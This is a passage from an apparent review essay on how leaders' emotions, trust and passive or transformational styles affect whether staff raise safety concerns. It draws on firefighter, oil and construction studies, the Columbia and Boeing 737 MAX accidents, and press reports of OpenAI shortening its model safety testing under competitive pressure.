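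On average across all teams, the leader's emotion made almost no difference to the score. Teams with high epistemic motivation did better after the angry speech, while teams with low epistemic motivation did better after the happy one. The study's coefficients imply that anger raised the score by about 1.2 standard deviations for teams one standard deviation above average in epistemic motivation, and that happiness raised it by about 1.4 for teams one standard deviation below average. These effects are very large, but the estimates are imprecise because there were only 35 teams, and the second is barely twice its standard error.

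The students' questionnaire answers supported the proposed mechanisms. The more motivated teams performed better where members thought the leader was dissatisfied with their work, while the less motivated teams performed better where members felt good and liked the leader.

Epistemic motivation, the desire to understand things thoroughly, depends on circumstances as well as on the person. It falls with time pressure and mental fatigue, and it rises when people are accountable for their work. So although safety researchers presumably have this desire, the results don't necessarily support showing them anger. Four days before a launch, tired researchers may react to a manager's anger without asking what it means. Van Kleef and colleagues advise managers not to show anger to staff who have a heavy workload and an approaching deadline.

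The experiment had no unemotional leader, so it cannot show that anger works better than calm. It also measured epistemic motivation indirectly, by asking participants whether they like rules and predictable situations. The students heard only one short speech from a stranger. Van Kleef and colleagues suggest that if a leader is angry too often, people may stop learning anything about their work from the anger and become more resentful.

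The intensity of the emotion matters too. *Leadership in the locker room* (2019), a study of sports coaches and their teams, found that players tried hardest when the coach was moderately unpleasant, rather than very unpleasant or hardly unpleasant at all. The paper's explanation is that moderate displeasure redirects the team's attention to what it should be doing.

The effect of a leader's emotions may also depend on the kind of work. In an experiment by Visser and colleagues (2013), which is included in the review by Clarkson and colleagues, 161 students had a leader who displayed either happiness or sadness. Students with the happy leader did better at generating ideas than at solving Sudoku puzzles, and the reverse was true for students with the sad leader. Thinking of new ways a model might be dangerous is similar to generating ideas, while checking whether a result is noise is more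 like solving a puzzle, so a single emotional style is unlikely to suit both.

### Affective presence and sharing information

Research on affective presence comes somewhat closer to situations where someone has to tell a colleague something unwelcome, which winning a game or solving a puzzle does not require. *Leader Affective Presence and Innovation in Teams* (Madrid, Totterdell and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 350 people in 87 teams at two public organisations in Chile, then 734 people in 69 teams at a private health organisation there.

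Team members rated how much dealing with their leader usually made them feel happy, enthusiastic and inspired, or stressed, tense and worried. They also rated how freely the team shared information. The leaders separately rated their team's innovation, for example how much thought it gave to new methods.

Teams whose leaders left them feeling good, an effect called positive affective presence, reported sharing more information. Positive presence accounted for 38 per cent of the differences in sharing between teams in the first study and 30 per cent in the second. Negative presence was associated with less sharing, but accounted for only 8 per cent of the differences in the first study and 11 per cent in the second.

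Madrid and colleagues proposed that good feelings lead to more sharing, which leads to more innovation. They estimated this indirect effect by multiplying the coefficients for the two steps. In the first study, the coefficients were 0.61 and 0.34, so the indirect effect was 0.21, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.39. In the second study it was 0.18, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.35. Both intervals exclude zero, but the effect could be anything from trivial to substantial.

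The second study also compared affective presence with other qualities of the leader, including the leader's own mood and whether the leader "says exactly what he or she means". Positive presence was the best predictor of both sharing and innovation, accounting for about half of the variation that all these qualities together explained. Negative presence did not significantly predict either outcome when the comparison included the other qualities.

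These results call for caution because the same people rated both the leader and the sharing, so a contented employee might have given both high marks. Leaders rated innovation, which avoids that problem, but they have an interest in calling their own teams innovative. Each study also collected all its answers in a single period of a week or two, so it can't show whether pleasant leaders encourage sharing or teams that already share information easily make their leaders pleasant to deal with.

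Members of the same team also rated their leader differently. Differences between leaders accounted for only 21 to 23 per cent of the variation in ratings of positive presence, and 12 to 19 per cent for negative presence. The rest came from differences within teams or from measurement error. Agreement within teams met the usual standard, and Madrid and colleagues consider it sufficient. Even so, a manager who cheers up most of a safety team may make one member anxious, and that member may be the one who has found a worrying result.

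The survey asked whether teammates shared information with one another, which takes less courage than telling a leader unwelcome news. In *Does Leader-Affective Presence Influence Communication of Creative Ideas Within Work Teams?*, Madrid, Totterdell and Niven (2016) found that team members at a consultancy who had creative ideas were less likely to withhold them when their leader tended to make people feel good. Creative ideas can also be received badly, but raising one seldom puts a launch date at risk, as raising a safety concern can.

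### What a reaction to bad news teaches people

A manager's reaction to one warning should affect whether staff raise the next one, as Edmondson's example of the two nurses suggests. The experimental evidence on this is indirect.

Madera and Smith (2009) asked 322 employees from various occupations to read about a company leader responding to a product recall. Clarkson and colleagues report that readers judged the leader more effective when he expressed sadness, or sadness mixed with anger, than when he expressed anger alone, which also left them with more negative feelings. A manager who shows regret over a failed safety test may therefore keep more respect than one who shows only anger. However, the employees were judging a stranger in a news story and had nothing to report to him.

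Followers' moods also affect their leaders. In an experiment by Tee and colleagues (2013) with 288 students, followers acted out good or bad moods while a leader directed them in building a model car. Leaders whose followers acted out bad moods felt worse, and observers and followers judged them less effective. A researcher who looks alarmed when she brings a result may therefore upset the manager whose reaction she fears. She may learn to wait for a good moment, and could lose two of her four days by doing so.

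None of these experiments tracked whether the same people spoke up again. Evidence linking bonds with a supervisor to speaking up about safety comes instead from the oil industry.

### Can a team have too much trust or warmth?

Some researchers doubt that more trust or warmth always helps. Langfred (2004), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, studied self-managing teams of MBA students and found that members who trusted each other monitored each other's work less. Where members also had a lot of individual autonomy, high trust went with worse performance. Safety researchers often have this kind of autonomy, each running experiments that nobody else fully understands. If they trust each other too much to check, an error in a test script can go unnoticed until launch.

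By contrast, De Jong and Elfring (2010) found that in established work teams, trust went with more monitoring and more effort, both of which helped performance. Student teams that will soon break up may see checking as an insult, while colleagues who expect to keep working together may see it as help. Langfred's result also depends on autonomy. A company can limit autonomy by requiring a second person to repeat important tests, so that staff don't have to distrust a colleague to check her work.

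In *The Limits of Psychological Safety*, Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023) found that performance on routine tasks improved with psychological safety up to a point and then declined. People who feel very free to experiment and make mistakes may pay less attention to getting standard work right. The decline was weaker where employees held each other accountable for results.

The finding matters more for routine testing, such as running the same checks on every new model, than for the rest of a safety team's work, much of which is not routine. A researcher who feels no embarrassment about skipping a check could miss a result that she would have felt free to report. The finding is little evidence of whether people in teams with very high psychological safety report fewer dangers. Edmondson would reply that psychological safety never meant lower standards, and the effect of accountability supports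 her view.

Charisma raises a different concern because it can make people believe a leader for the wrong reasons. In an experiment by Johnson (2009), which Clarkson and colleagues also review, people who watched a speech by a leader in a good mood performed better than those who watched one by a leader in a bad mood. The advantage disappeared when other people read transcripts of the speeches, so it came from the delivery rather than the content.

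Eberly and Fong (2013) found that students judged leaders who expressed positive emotions to be more sincere than leaders who expressed negative ones. In a three-week study by Sy, Choi and Johnson (2013), a group's mood after meeting its leader influenced how charismatic the group considered the leader a week later. So a chief executive who announces a launch enthusiastically may seem more sincere without offering any evidence about the model's safety.

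Admiration may also make followers more guarded. *The Awestruck Effect* (Menges et al., 2015) found that people suppressed their emotions in front of charismatic leaders but not in front of leaders who gave them individual consideration. Someone who hides alarm withholds a useful signal from the leader, though she may still state her objection in words. Defenders of warmth can fairly reply that giving people individual attention seems to avoid this effect.

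Loyalty could plausibly also keep employees silent in close-knit teams or when they are fond of their leader. The experiments on charisma cannot show how much dissent charisma or loyalty prevents, because they measured mood, performance and opinions of the leader but did not count objections.

### Two managers and one test result

Suppose the researcher with the worrying laboratory result has a warm but evasive manager. He thanks her for her care, asks how she is coping with the long hours and says he is sure it will all work out. He doesn't order another test or tell anyone else. In another company, a researcher brings the same result to a reserved manager. The manager barely looks up and doesn't thank her. She asks how many runs there were, assigns a second person to repeat them and, that afternoon, tells the executive in charge of the launch. Two days later, she sends the researcher a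 short message explaining what the executive decided and why.

Based on the experiments, the first researcher should leave the meeting in a better mood and will probably spread some of it to her colleagues. She may also think her manager is sincere. If he affects most people this way, the surveys in Chile suggest that his team will share information more freely, though the surveys cannot show that he is the cause.

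The manager's good cheer also misleads the researcher. She may conclude that he has seen such results before and that this one is probably noise. If so, his kindness has made her less likely to check it. In the experiment by Sy and colleagues, groups with cheerful leaders put in less effort, which is consistent with this, but nobody in that experiment had a danger to investigate.

The second researcher may spend the afternoon worrying that she has annoyed her manager. The manager's order to repeat the test is then better information than her expression was. According to Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's theory, the researcher should now think more highly of her manager's ability and integrity, even if she is unsure of the manager's benevolence. Zohar's account of safety climate predicts the same for her colleagues, who will see that a warning led to action.

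Only the reserved manager has made this result more likely to affect the launch, as her actions alone show. It is harder to predict what will happen with the next doubtful result. If staff learn mainly from consequences, the warm manager's team will gradually stop bringing him problems, because nothing happens when they do. If they respond mainly to how a conversation feels, they will keep coming to him, and the reserved manager will hear only from people confident enough to face her. Van Kleef's model suggests that time pressure should make the second outcome more likely, since tired people rely more on their immediate reactions and less on interpretation.

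The experiments don't show which of these predictions is right, because none of them measured whether people kept reporting problems to a leader who had ignored or acted on earlier reports. A manager who is warm and also acts on warnings would not need to know which is right. A manager who finds warmth difficult could at least remove one reason for silence by telling the researcher in advance that a frown is about the result and not about her.

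## Trust in leaders where the work is dangerous

The experiments on leaders' emotions put nobody in danger, but researchers have also studied firefighters, oil workers and builders, who can die if a colleague or supervisor lets them down. Two of the main results appear to conflict. Firefighters facing danger trust co-workers for their integrity, while oil workers speak up about hazards when they have an emotional bond with their supervisor.

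### What firefighters trust one another to do

*Trust in Typical and High-Reliability Contexts* (Colquitt, LePine and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of task that the same firefighters do. Typical tasks, such as cleaning the station or cooking for the shift, are predictable and safe, while high-reliability tasks, such as searching a burning building, are unpredictable and dangerous.

For high-reliability tasks, firefighters' trust in a co-worker depended on the co-worker's integrity. For typical tasks, trust also depended on benevolence and on identification, a sense of sharing the other person's aims and identity. This is probably because a firefighter inside a burning building needs a partner who will do what they agreed, and the partner's kindness at other times helps little.

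Trust in high-reliability tasks predicted firefighters' physical symptoms, while trust in typical tasks predicted their withdrawal from work. The relationship between trust in high-reliability tasks and job performance was more positive where dangerous and unpredictable calls were more frequent. The weak average correlation between trust in leaders and performance in ordinary workplaces may therefore understate the link in jobs where people's lives depend on their colleagues. However, the firefighters rated their trust in co-workers, not officers.

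### Trusting someone nobody has seen in a fire

Firefighters rarely see how a colleague behaves in a fire, because only about 4 per cent of calls to American fire stations involve one. In *The Hidden Side of Trust*, Pratt, Lepisto and Dane (2019) studied how firefighters decide whom to trust despite this. The researchers did 63 interviews, about half in the Midwest and half in a New England department of 160 firefighters, and spent 65 hours watching firefighters at work. One firefighter had worked for almost two years without a fire.

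The firefighters sorted their colleagues into four types. A "worker" works hard close to the flames. A "spark" is passionate about the job and sometimes turns up at fires while off duty. A "paycheck" does the job for the money and the time off. A "book smart" has a college education and supposedly no common sense. Stories about how each type behaves at a fire circulated in every station, although the people telling them had rarely seen the events.

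Firefighters quickly assigned these labels to each other by watching daily life at the station. They noticed who checked his air tank first thing in the morning, who helped with the shopping and who washed the dishes. One man, six months into the job, permanently lost a colleague's trust by refusing to clean toilets. If firefighters know that Sam is a worker, and have heard in stories that workers never abandon a partner, they feel able to follow Sam into a burning building.

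The labels then persisted because firefighters discounted new evidence. They considered a colleague's performance at medical emergencies too different from firefighting to count, they distrusted certificates, and they rarely trained. One man who had been late to work twice in his early days said he still had that reputation eight years later.

Officers also made the labels harder to disprove. They sometimes gave "paycheck" and "book-smart" firefighters less critical jobs, such as parking the truck, so these men had no chance to show they could do better. When seniority rules put such a man on the team entering a building, one chief sent extra firefighters to back him up, which left other positions short-staffed and confirmed the belief that he could not manage alone.

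The labels may still contain some truth. In a survey of firefighters in California, Pratt and his co-authors found that people who saw firefighting as a calling were more altruistic and more likely to have been nominated for a valour award. Respondents, even those who did the job for the pay, also trusted a fictional colleague with a calling more than one who was there for the pay. But the interviews cannot show how often the labels are wrong, because the stations kept so little evidence that could correct them.

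These interviews may also explain why Colquitt and colleagues found that trust in typical tasks and trust in dangerous ones were highly correlated. Pratt and colleagues suggest that, through stories and labels, trust formed at the station extends to the fire. If so, a firefighter who credits a co-worker with integrity in a fire may be judging partly by how that co-worker handles station chores such as the washing-up.

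Employees often have to trust senior executives on similarly thin evidence, because they see little of the many kinds of work executives do. People at an AI developer, for example, may never have seen how their chief executive reacts to severe danger. Trust based on unrelated evidence could make people less careful. Conchie and Donald (2008), in *The functions and development of safety-specific trust and distrust*, note that safety professionals tend to assume trust is good for safety, although some studies have linked trust to bad outcomes and distrust to good ones.

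### How oil industry supervisors get people to speak up

Much of the research on leaders in dangerous trades uses the concept of safety-specific transformational leadership, which Barling and colleagues proposed in 2002. *Reconciling General and Safety-Specific Transformational Leadership* (Nguyen, Turner and colleagues, 2023) describes its four parts: supervisors put safety first in their own conduct, encourage workers to aim for better safety, use workers' knowledge and ideas to improve it, and pay attention to each person's safety.

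In *Promoting safety voice with safety-specific transformational leadership*, Conchie, Taylor and Donald (2012) examined why this leadership style goes with more safety voice. They tested a multi-step model using 150 supervisor-employee pairs in the British oil industry.

A supervisor's leadership first affects what employees believe about their relationship with the supervisor. Employees have more affect-based trust in supervisors who lead in this way.

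Employees who trust their supervisor are more willing to tell them sensitive things. A worker who feels cared for might admit to skipping a check or misunderstanding a procedure. Employees who are more willing to disclose such things then do more to point out hazards and suggest safer ways of working.

Affect-based trust led to disclosure, but disclosure led to safety voice only when employees' willingness to rely on their supervisor was moderate to high. This may be because a worker who confides in a supervisor still sees no point in reporting a leaking valve if they don't expect the supervisor to get it fixed.

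The warm but evasive manager described earlier would probably do well on the first steps. But if his researcher learns that she cannot rely on him to act on what she tells him, then under the model, her fondness for him should no longer make her warn him more often.

Conchie, Taylor and Donald conclude that leaders who want warnings should go beyond "good reason" arguments and develop emotional bonds with their employees. The reliance result means that a bond alone is not enough. McAllister's scale, the usual measure of affect-based trust, also covers something close to disclosure, so part of the link between affect-based trust and disclosure could come from the scale's wording.

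Wording may affect the measure of leadership too. In one common questionnaire, employees rate whether their supervisor encourages them to express ideas and opinions about safety, which nearly describes safety voice. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this problem among 148 British construction workers and found no sign that shared wording had inflated their results. However, they measured whether workers followed safety rules and took part in safety activities, and speaking up is closer to the questionnaire's wording than either of these behaviours.

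Personality could also produce such correlations, because a conscientious employee may work safely and speak well of any boss. *Transformational leadership and employee safety performance* (Inness et al., 2010) reduced this problem by studying 159 people who each had two jobs with different supervisors. The best-fitting model linked a person's safety performance in each job to the leadership in that same job. This is better evidence that supervisors matter than a survey of people with one boss each, though the study did not test whether trust explained the link.

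### What low trust does to a safety message

In an earlier paper, *The moderating role of safety-specific trust*, Conchie and Donald (2009) studied 139 pairs in the British construction industry. They asked whether leaders produce trust, which then produces safer behaviour, or whether the effect of a leader's efforts depends on how much trust employees already have.

One study found that safety-specific transformational leadership had a significant effect on employees' safety citizenship, which means voluntary acts that make work safer, when they had high or moderate trust in their supervisor on safety matters, but not when trust was low. A plausible reason is that workers who distrust a supervisor take a speech about safety as an attempt to avoid blame.

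The later oil study suggests that trust can play both roles, depending on how researchers define it. Leadership had its effect through affect-based trust and willingness to disclose, but that effect depended on willingness to rely on the supervisor. A distrusted leader may therefore have to become reliable before talking about safety does any good.

*Transformational leadership, intrinsic motivation and trust* (Conchie, 2013) used two surveys of British construction workers to study intrinsic motivation, which people have when they do something because they find it worthwhile in itself. Safety-specific transformational leadership was linked to safety behaviour through this motivation, and the link depended on how much employees trusted their leader.

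Intrinsic motivation explained the link between leadership and speaking up, but not the link between leadership and helping colleagues. Leaders may still encourage helping in some other way. The difference may arise because a worker who challenges how a job is done risks an argument and so needs a stronger reason of their own, whereas helping a colleague with a heavy load rarely annoys anyone. Many measures of voluntary safety behaviour combine the two behaviours, which could hide what makes people speak up.

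Conchie, Taylor and Charlton (2011), in *Trust and distrust in safety leadership*, used paired comparisons to find out which qualities matter most in a supervisor. They asked 85 British construction employees to choose between two qualities at a time. This method makes people set priorities, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call every quality very important. It also reveals inconsistent answers, such as preferring honesty to competence and competence to concern, but concern to honesty. Of the 85 employees, 56 gave consistent rankings for trust and 53 for distrust.

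Honesty, which stood for integrity, came first for both trust and distrust. Competence and concern for employees came in opposite orders for trust and distrust, so a supervisor who removes the main reasons for distrust may not have done what is most needed to earn trust. The sample was small, and employees may not know which qualities influence them. Still, the result makes it harder to read the oil study as proof that warmth matters more than integrity.

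### Leaders who wait for something to go wrong

Passive leaders avoid acting until a mistake or accident forces them to. In *Divergent Effects of Transformational and Passive Leadership on Employee Safety*, Kelloway, Mullen and Francis (2006) found that employees' answers fitted two separate dimensions, transformational and passive leadership, and that passive leadership improved the prediction of safety outcomes beyond what transformational leadership predicted. This contradicts the theory of transformational leadership, which implies that measuring passivity should add no information once researchers know how transformational a leader is.

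A supervisor can be inspiring at some times and absent at others. In the study's model, passive leadership lowers the safety climate and employees' safety consciousness, meaning their awareness of hazards and safe practice. Transformational leadership raises both. Safety climate and safety consciousness in turn predict accidents and injuries. These findings suggest that an executive who gives excellent talks on safety but ignores reports until something breaks would harm safety, and that the talks may not make up for the harm.

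Larger reviews mostly agree that passive leadership does harm, but they disagree about whether it reduces participation in voluntary safety activities. Haskayne School of Business' *When safety is at stake, clarity and context seem to matter more* (2022) summarises research at the University of Calgary that combined studies of 104,364 employees. Passive leadership was associated with a worse safety climate, less participation in safety activities and more injuries. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Safety Leadership on Safety Participation of Employee*, combined 35 samples and found no effect of passive leadership on participation. Passive leaders could still make accidents more likely in other ways, such as by leaving known hazards in place.

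A supervisor's response to a warning may also affect injuries. *Speaking up under constraints*, a 2026 study of young construction workers, cites evidence that workers had fewer injuries later if their supervisors were receptive when they spoke up. This is only an association, and receptive supervisors may run safer sites in other ways.

### Inspiration or clear instructions?

*Impact of leadership styles on safety performance in risky workplaces* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the newest meta-analysis, combined 102 studies of 107,109 people. Transformational leadership had a correlation of 0.24 with employees' safety performance, which is about 6 per cent of shared variance. The correlation was 0.28 for taking part in voluntary safety activities and 0.20 for following safety rules.

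Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the explained variance in safety performance was due to each of ten leadership styles. Transformational leadership had the largest share at 21.4 per cent, followed by authentic leadership at 21.3 per cent. The styles overlap heavily (transformational and authentic leadership correlate at 0.75), so a slightly different set of studies could easily reverse the order.

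The Calgary team of Lyubykh, Turner and colleagues (2022) reached a different ranking in *A Meta-Analysis of Leadership and Workplace Safety*, which used 194 samples and grouped leadership into five broad categories. Task-oriented leadership contributed most overall, followed by relational leadership, which concerns how leaders treat people. Change-oriented leadership, which includes the transformational style, was not the largest contributor to any of the seven safety outcomes, although workplace safety researchers had studied it more than any other model. The team's explanation is that clear instructions help people work safely, while an inspiring vision can leave them unsure what to do.

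Part of this disagreement probably comes from how the researchers sorted leaders. Li and colleagues had no single category for task-oriented leadership, so its effect may be spread across several of their categories. They also counted only what employees said about their own behaviour and left out accident and injury records. The Calgary team included injuries, so its results are more useful for judging whether people are safer. But it also found signs of publication bias, and of inflated correlations when all the answers came from one source, so the true relationships are probably weaker.

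It is unclear whether leadership matters more where the work is more dangerous. Li and colleagues found that the correlation between transformational leadership and safety performance was 0.22 in high-risk work such as mining, 0.26 in medium-risk work and 0.28 in low-risk work such as office jobs. But Zhao and colleagues found that leadership influenced participation in safety activities more strongly in high-risk industries. Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible reason for the lower correlation in high-risk work. Where danger is obvious, safety is already part of everyone's job, so general good leadership and safety-specific leadership are hard to tell apart. Where danger is less obvious, employees may see safety as competing with performance, and they need to be told which one their leader wants.

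Harsh leaders may also get obedience but not warnings. Li and colleagues report that, across three samples totalling 948 people, destructive leadership correlated at 0.54 with following safety rules but at −0.39 with taking part in safety activities. Three samples are too few to rely on, and the Calgary team found that destructive leadership made everything worse. Even so, this difference is a reason not to treat rule-following as evidence that people feel free to speak, since workers who fear the foreman can wear their helmets but keep quiet about a cracked beam.

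### Why firefighters and oil workers seem to differ

The firefighters judged the co-worker beside them, while the oil workers judged a supervisor. A co-worker can abandon a firefighter in a building but usually has no power over promotion or pay. A supervisor can do a lot of harm by punishing the person who reports a hazard. In the model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, people weigh their trust against the risk of the particular act, so the two groups unsurprisingly look for different qualities. Both need someone who keeps an agreement under pressure, but the oil workers also need someone who won't use an admission against them.

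Reporting a hazard also differs from searching a burning building, where there is no time to talk, because it involves a conversation, usually before anything has gone wrong. In that way it is like the firefighters' typical tasks, for which benevolence mattered as well as integrity.

Rosing, Boer and Buengeler (2022), in *When timing is key*, found a similar shift in a scenario experiment with 125 firefighters and a survey of 165. During an operation, firefighters had more trust in autocratic leaders, who make decisions alone, because they seemed more able. During the debriefing, firefighters had more trust in democratic leaders, who share decisions, because they seemed more benevolent. Differences between trades cannot explain the change, because everyone in both studies was a firefighter.

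These results suggest that concern for people matters more once the danger has passed and a leader needs to hear what went wrong. A fire officer who gives curt orders at the scene could miss useful information by running the debriefing the same way. But Rosing and colleagues left integrity out of their hypotheses, so they did not test whether it mattered more than ability during the fire or more than benevolence afterwards.

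Other evidence suggests that integrity matters in conversations too. British construction workers ranked honesty first when judging supervisors. In *Factors that contribute to trustworthiness across levels of authority*, Rapp and Wilson (2022) studied teams that manage wildfires in the United States and concluded that, to be trustworthy, members need to communicate honestly and effectively as well as be technically competent. They also advise supervisors to make decisions with the people who report to them.

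Finally, the two studies measured different outcomes. Colquitt, LePine and their co-authors related firefighters' trust to symptoms, withdrawal and performance, but did not examine whether they reported hazards. Conchie, Taylor and Donald examined safety voice among oil workers, but not how well they performed in an emergency. The results could both be correct if integrity matters most for working together in danger and an emotional bond adds to people's willingness to speak up beforehand.

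Researchers could test this directly by asking the same crew members about their officer's integrity and benevolence, then recording how they work together in emergencies and how often they report hazards. If benevolence predicted reporting even among crews who considered their officer honest and reliable, the case for emotional bonds would be much stronger. Until then, the oil study is more relevant to safety staff at an AI developer, who usually have days rather than seconds to raise a concern. It gives them reason to want a manager who is reliable as well as caring.

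## Commercial pressure in accident investigations and in AI release decisions

Executives set the budgets and deadlines that supervisors in dangerous trades work to. Much of what researchers know about how this pressure affects safety comes from accident investigations. Investigators often find a long series of decisions that each seemed reasonable at the time but slightly reduced the safety margin, and they rarely find an executive who knowingly accepted a disaster.

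### How caution wears away

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained this pattern in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily practice as a point moving inside three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if its practice crosses the first, has more work than its staff can manage if it crosses the second, and has an accident if it crosses the third.

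Managers watch the accounts and ask for more output at lower cost to avoid bankruptcy. Staff avoid overload by finding quicker ways to do the job. People constantly try small changes to how they work and keep the ones that save time or money. Both pressures therefore push practice towards the point where accidents happen, which is harder to see than the limits set by bankruptcy and overload.

Backup protections hide the drift. If a team skips one check, another usually catches the error, so the shortcut appears safe. But the team responsible for that other check may be cutting back too, because it relies on the first team. Eventually an ordinary mistake gets past both. Rasmussen thought there was little use in blaming whoever made the mistake, because someone else would soon have made a similar one. He doubted that safety campaigns could counter the drift for longer than people kept up the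 effort, and preferred to show people where the boundary was.

A team that tests AI models could drift in this way. Suppose it normally has three weeks, but one launch is running late, so it finishes in two by leaving out the repeat runs. Nothing bad happens after the release, and the next project plan allows two weeks.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied what happens to warning signs during such a drift. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she asked why NASA had kept flying space shuttles after finding that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in their booster rockets. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, and found the same sequence before flight after flight:

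1. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for.
2. They formally recorded it as an added risk.
3. They studied the damage and worked out why the seals had held and how much margin remained.
4. Managers and engineers officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back.

They then took the safe return as evidence that they had been right to accept the risk. When engineers next found damage of that size, it was within their experience, and only worse damage would have alarmed them. Vaughan found that most of these people were following NASA's rules, so they did not think they had done anything wrong. Careful analysis did not protect them, because they used each analysis as a precedent for accepting damage that should have been a warning. Kroll and colleagues add that knowledge of the seal problem was spread across many teams at NASA and its contractors, which made it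 harder for anyone to see the whole risk.

### The loss of Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven on 1 February 2003. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing through the damage during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report that August.

NASA's leaders had set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for a part that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The station had run far over budget, and the leaders treated the date as a test of whether the agency could keep its promises. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the launch date.

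The shuttle's design requirements did not allow debris to hit it, but many people knew that the tank shed foam. The Board found that this had happened on more than 80 per cent of the flights with usable pictures. Because shuttles kept returning safely despite the foam, managers came to see it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster. Managers chose not to classify this as a problem that required the most formal follow-up, and the flights continued.

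Engineers saw the foam strike on film the day after Columbia's launch. They could not tell how bad the damage was, so they tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, which would have required military help. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures, found nobody who would claim one, and ended the request. The engineers had asked through their own department instead of the mission's chain of command, and managers took this as a sign that the matter was not urgent.

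Without pictures, the engineers had to estimate the damage with a tool not designed for such a large piece of foam. Managers wanted proof that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally demanded proof that it was safe. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote in an email that refusing to seek pictures was wrong and almost irresponsible. He showed the email to a colleague but did not send it.

Members of the engineering team told the Board they had expected ridicule from colleagues and managers if they pressed their objections. Managers said they had heard no serious concern. The Board replied that this was partly because the managers had not asked or listened, and it concluded that NASA's culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam had. The engineers lacked psychological safety in Edmondson's sense, but a friendlier meeting might not have been enough, because Ham's question made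 a formal requirement a condition for getting more evidence.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011, Airbus was selling large numbers of a new fuel-efficient airliner, the A320neo. Boeing responded by putting bigger engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

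The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that Boeing's managers had kept a countdown clock in a conference room. But engineers probably learned more about priorities from a sales agreement in which Boeing promised to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if pilots who already flew the 737 needed simulator training for the MAX. An engineer who wanted to tell pilots more about MCAS was therefore arguing for something that could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

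Some Boeing employees had known of the hazard for years. In 2012, a company test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis still assumed that airline pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2015, an engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

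These warnings did not leave the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf. Several of them knew about the slow reaction in the simulator but did not tell the FAA. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing instead argued to regulators that the system's success on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, even though the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots.

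The House committee also obtained a survey that Boeing carried out in 2016, two years before the first crash, among the employees who did checks for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes. He asked Boeing to stop the production line, but Boeing kept it running. Crash investigators did not blame factory errors for either accident, so we can learn from Pierson's warning how Boeing treated a request to stop, but little about why the planes crashed.

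In 2024, a panel of experts convened by the FAA reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Although Boeing had been telling employees for five years that safety came first, they still doubted that its reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

### What an inquiry cannot show

Investigators know the outcome, so the relevant email stands out from the thousands of others that managers received that month. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, describes this hindsight bias as focusing on what people did wrong instead of on what made sense in their circumstances. If the foam had missed Columbia's wing, few people would remember Ham's decision, and a historian might have praised NASA for saving satellite time.

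Investigators also study the organisations that had accidents and seldom examine similar ones that did not. Many companies have countdown clocks, tight deadlines and engineers who write emails they never send. If these are equally common in companies with good safety records, they do not explain accidents. An inquiry into one disaster cannot test this. The surveys of leadership and injuries in dangerous trades have faults, but they at least include workplaces without accidents.

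The 2012 simulator result and the 2016 survey are less open to these objections because people recorded them beforehand and did not have to rely on memory. They show that warnings existed and did not reach the people who needed them, but they can't show how often a company ignores such warnings without serious consequences.

### How long OpenAI tested its models

No public inquiry with powers like the House committee's has examined a release decision at an AI developer. The nearest equivalents are the companies' own documents and press reports based on interviews with staff.

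In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its model GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. According to one employee, the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests but was not the best way to do them. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

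The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving employees and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work. People familiar with the tests blamed competition for the shorter schedule. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

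Testing periods of six months, one week and a few days look like Rasmussen's drift, but they are not fully comparable. GPT-4 was a large advance over earlier models, while some later releases changed less, and computers can now run tests in an afternoon that once took people weeks. The tester's comment about the two months is more worrying than these figures, because it concerns dangers that people found only after using the model for a long time. Most of the critics were anonymous, so their accounts are harder to check, but both newspapers spoke to several people and OpenAI did not deny that testing had become quicker.

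### What the written rules say about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have written policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous, and both policies now account for competition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels and sets the safeguards required at each level. In April 2025, the company added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

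Before using the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks in the world had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous ability from one company's model protects people less once they can get it from another company.

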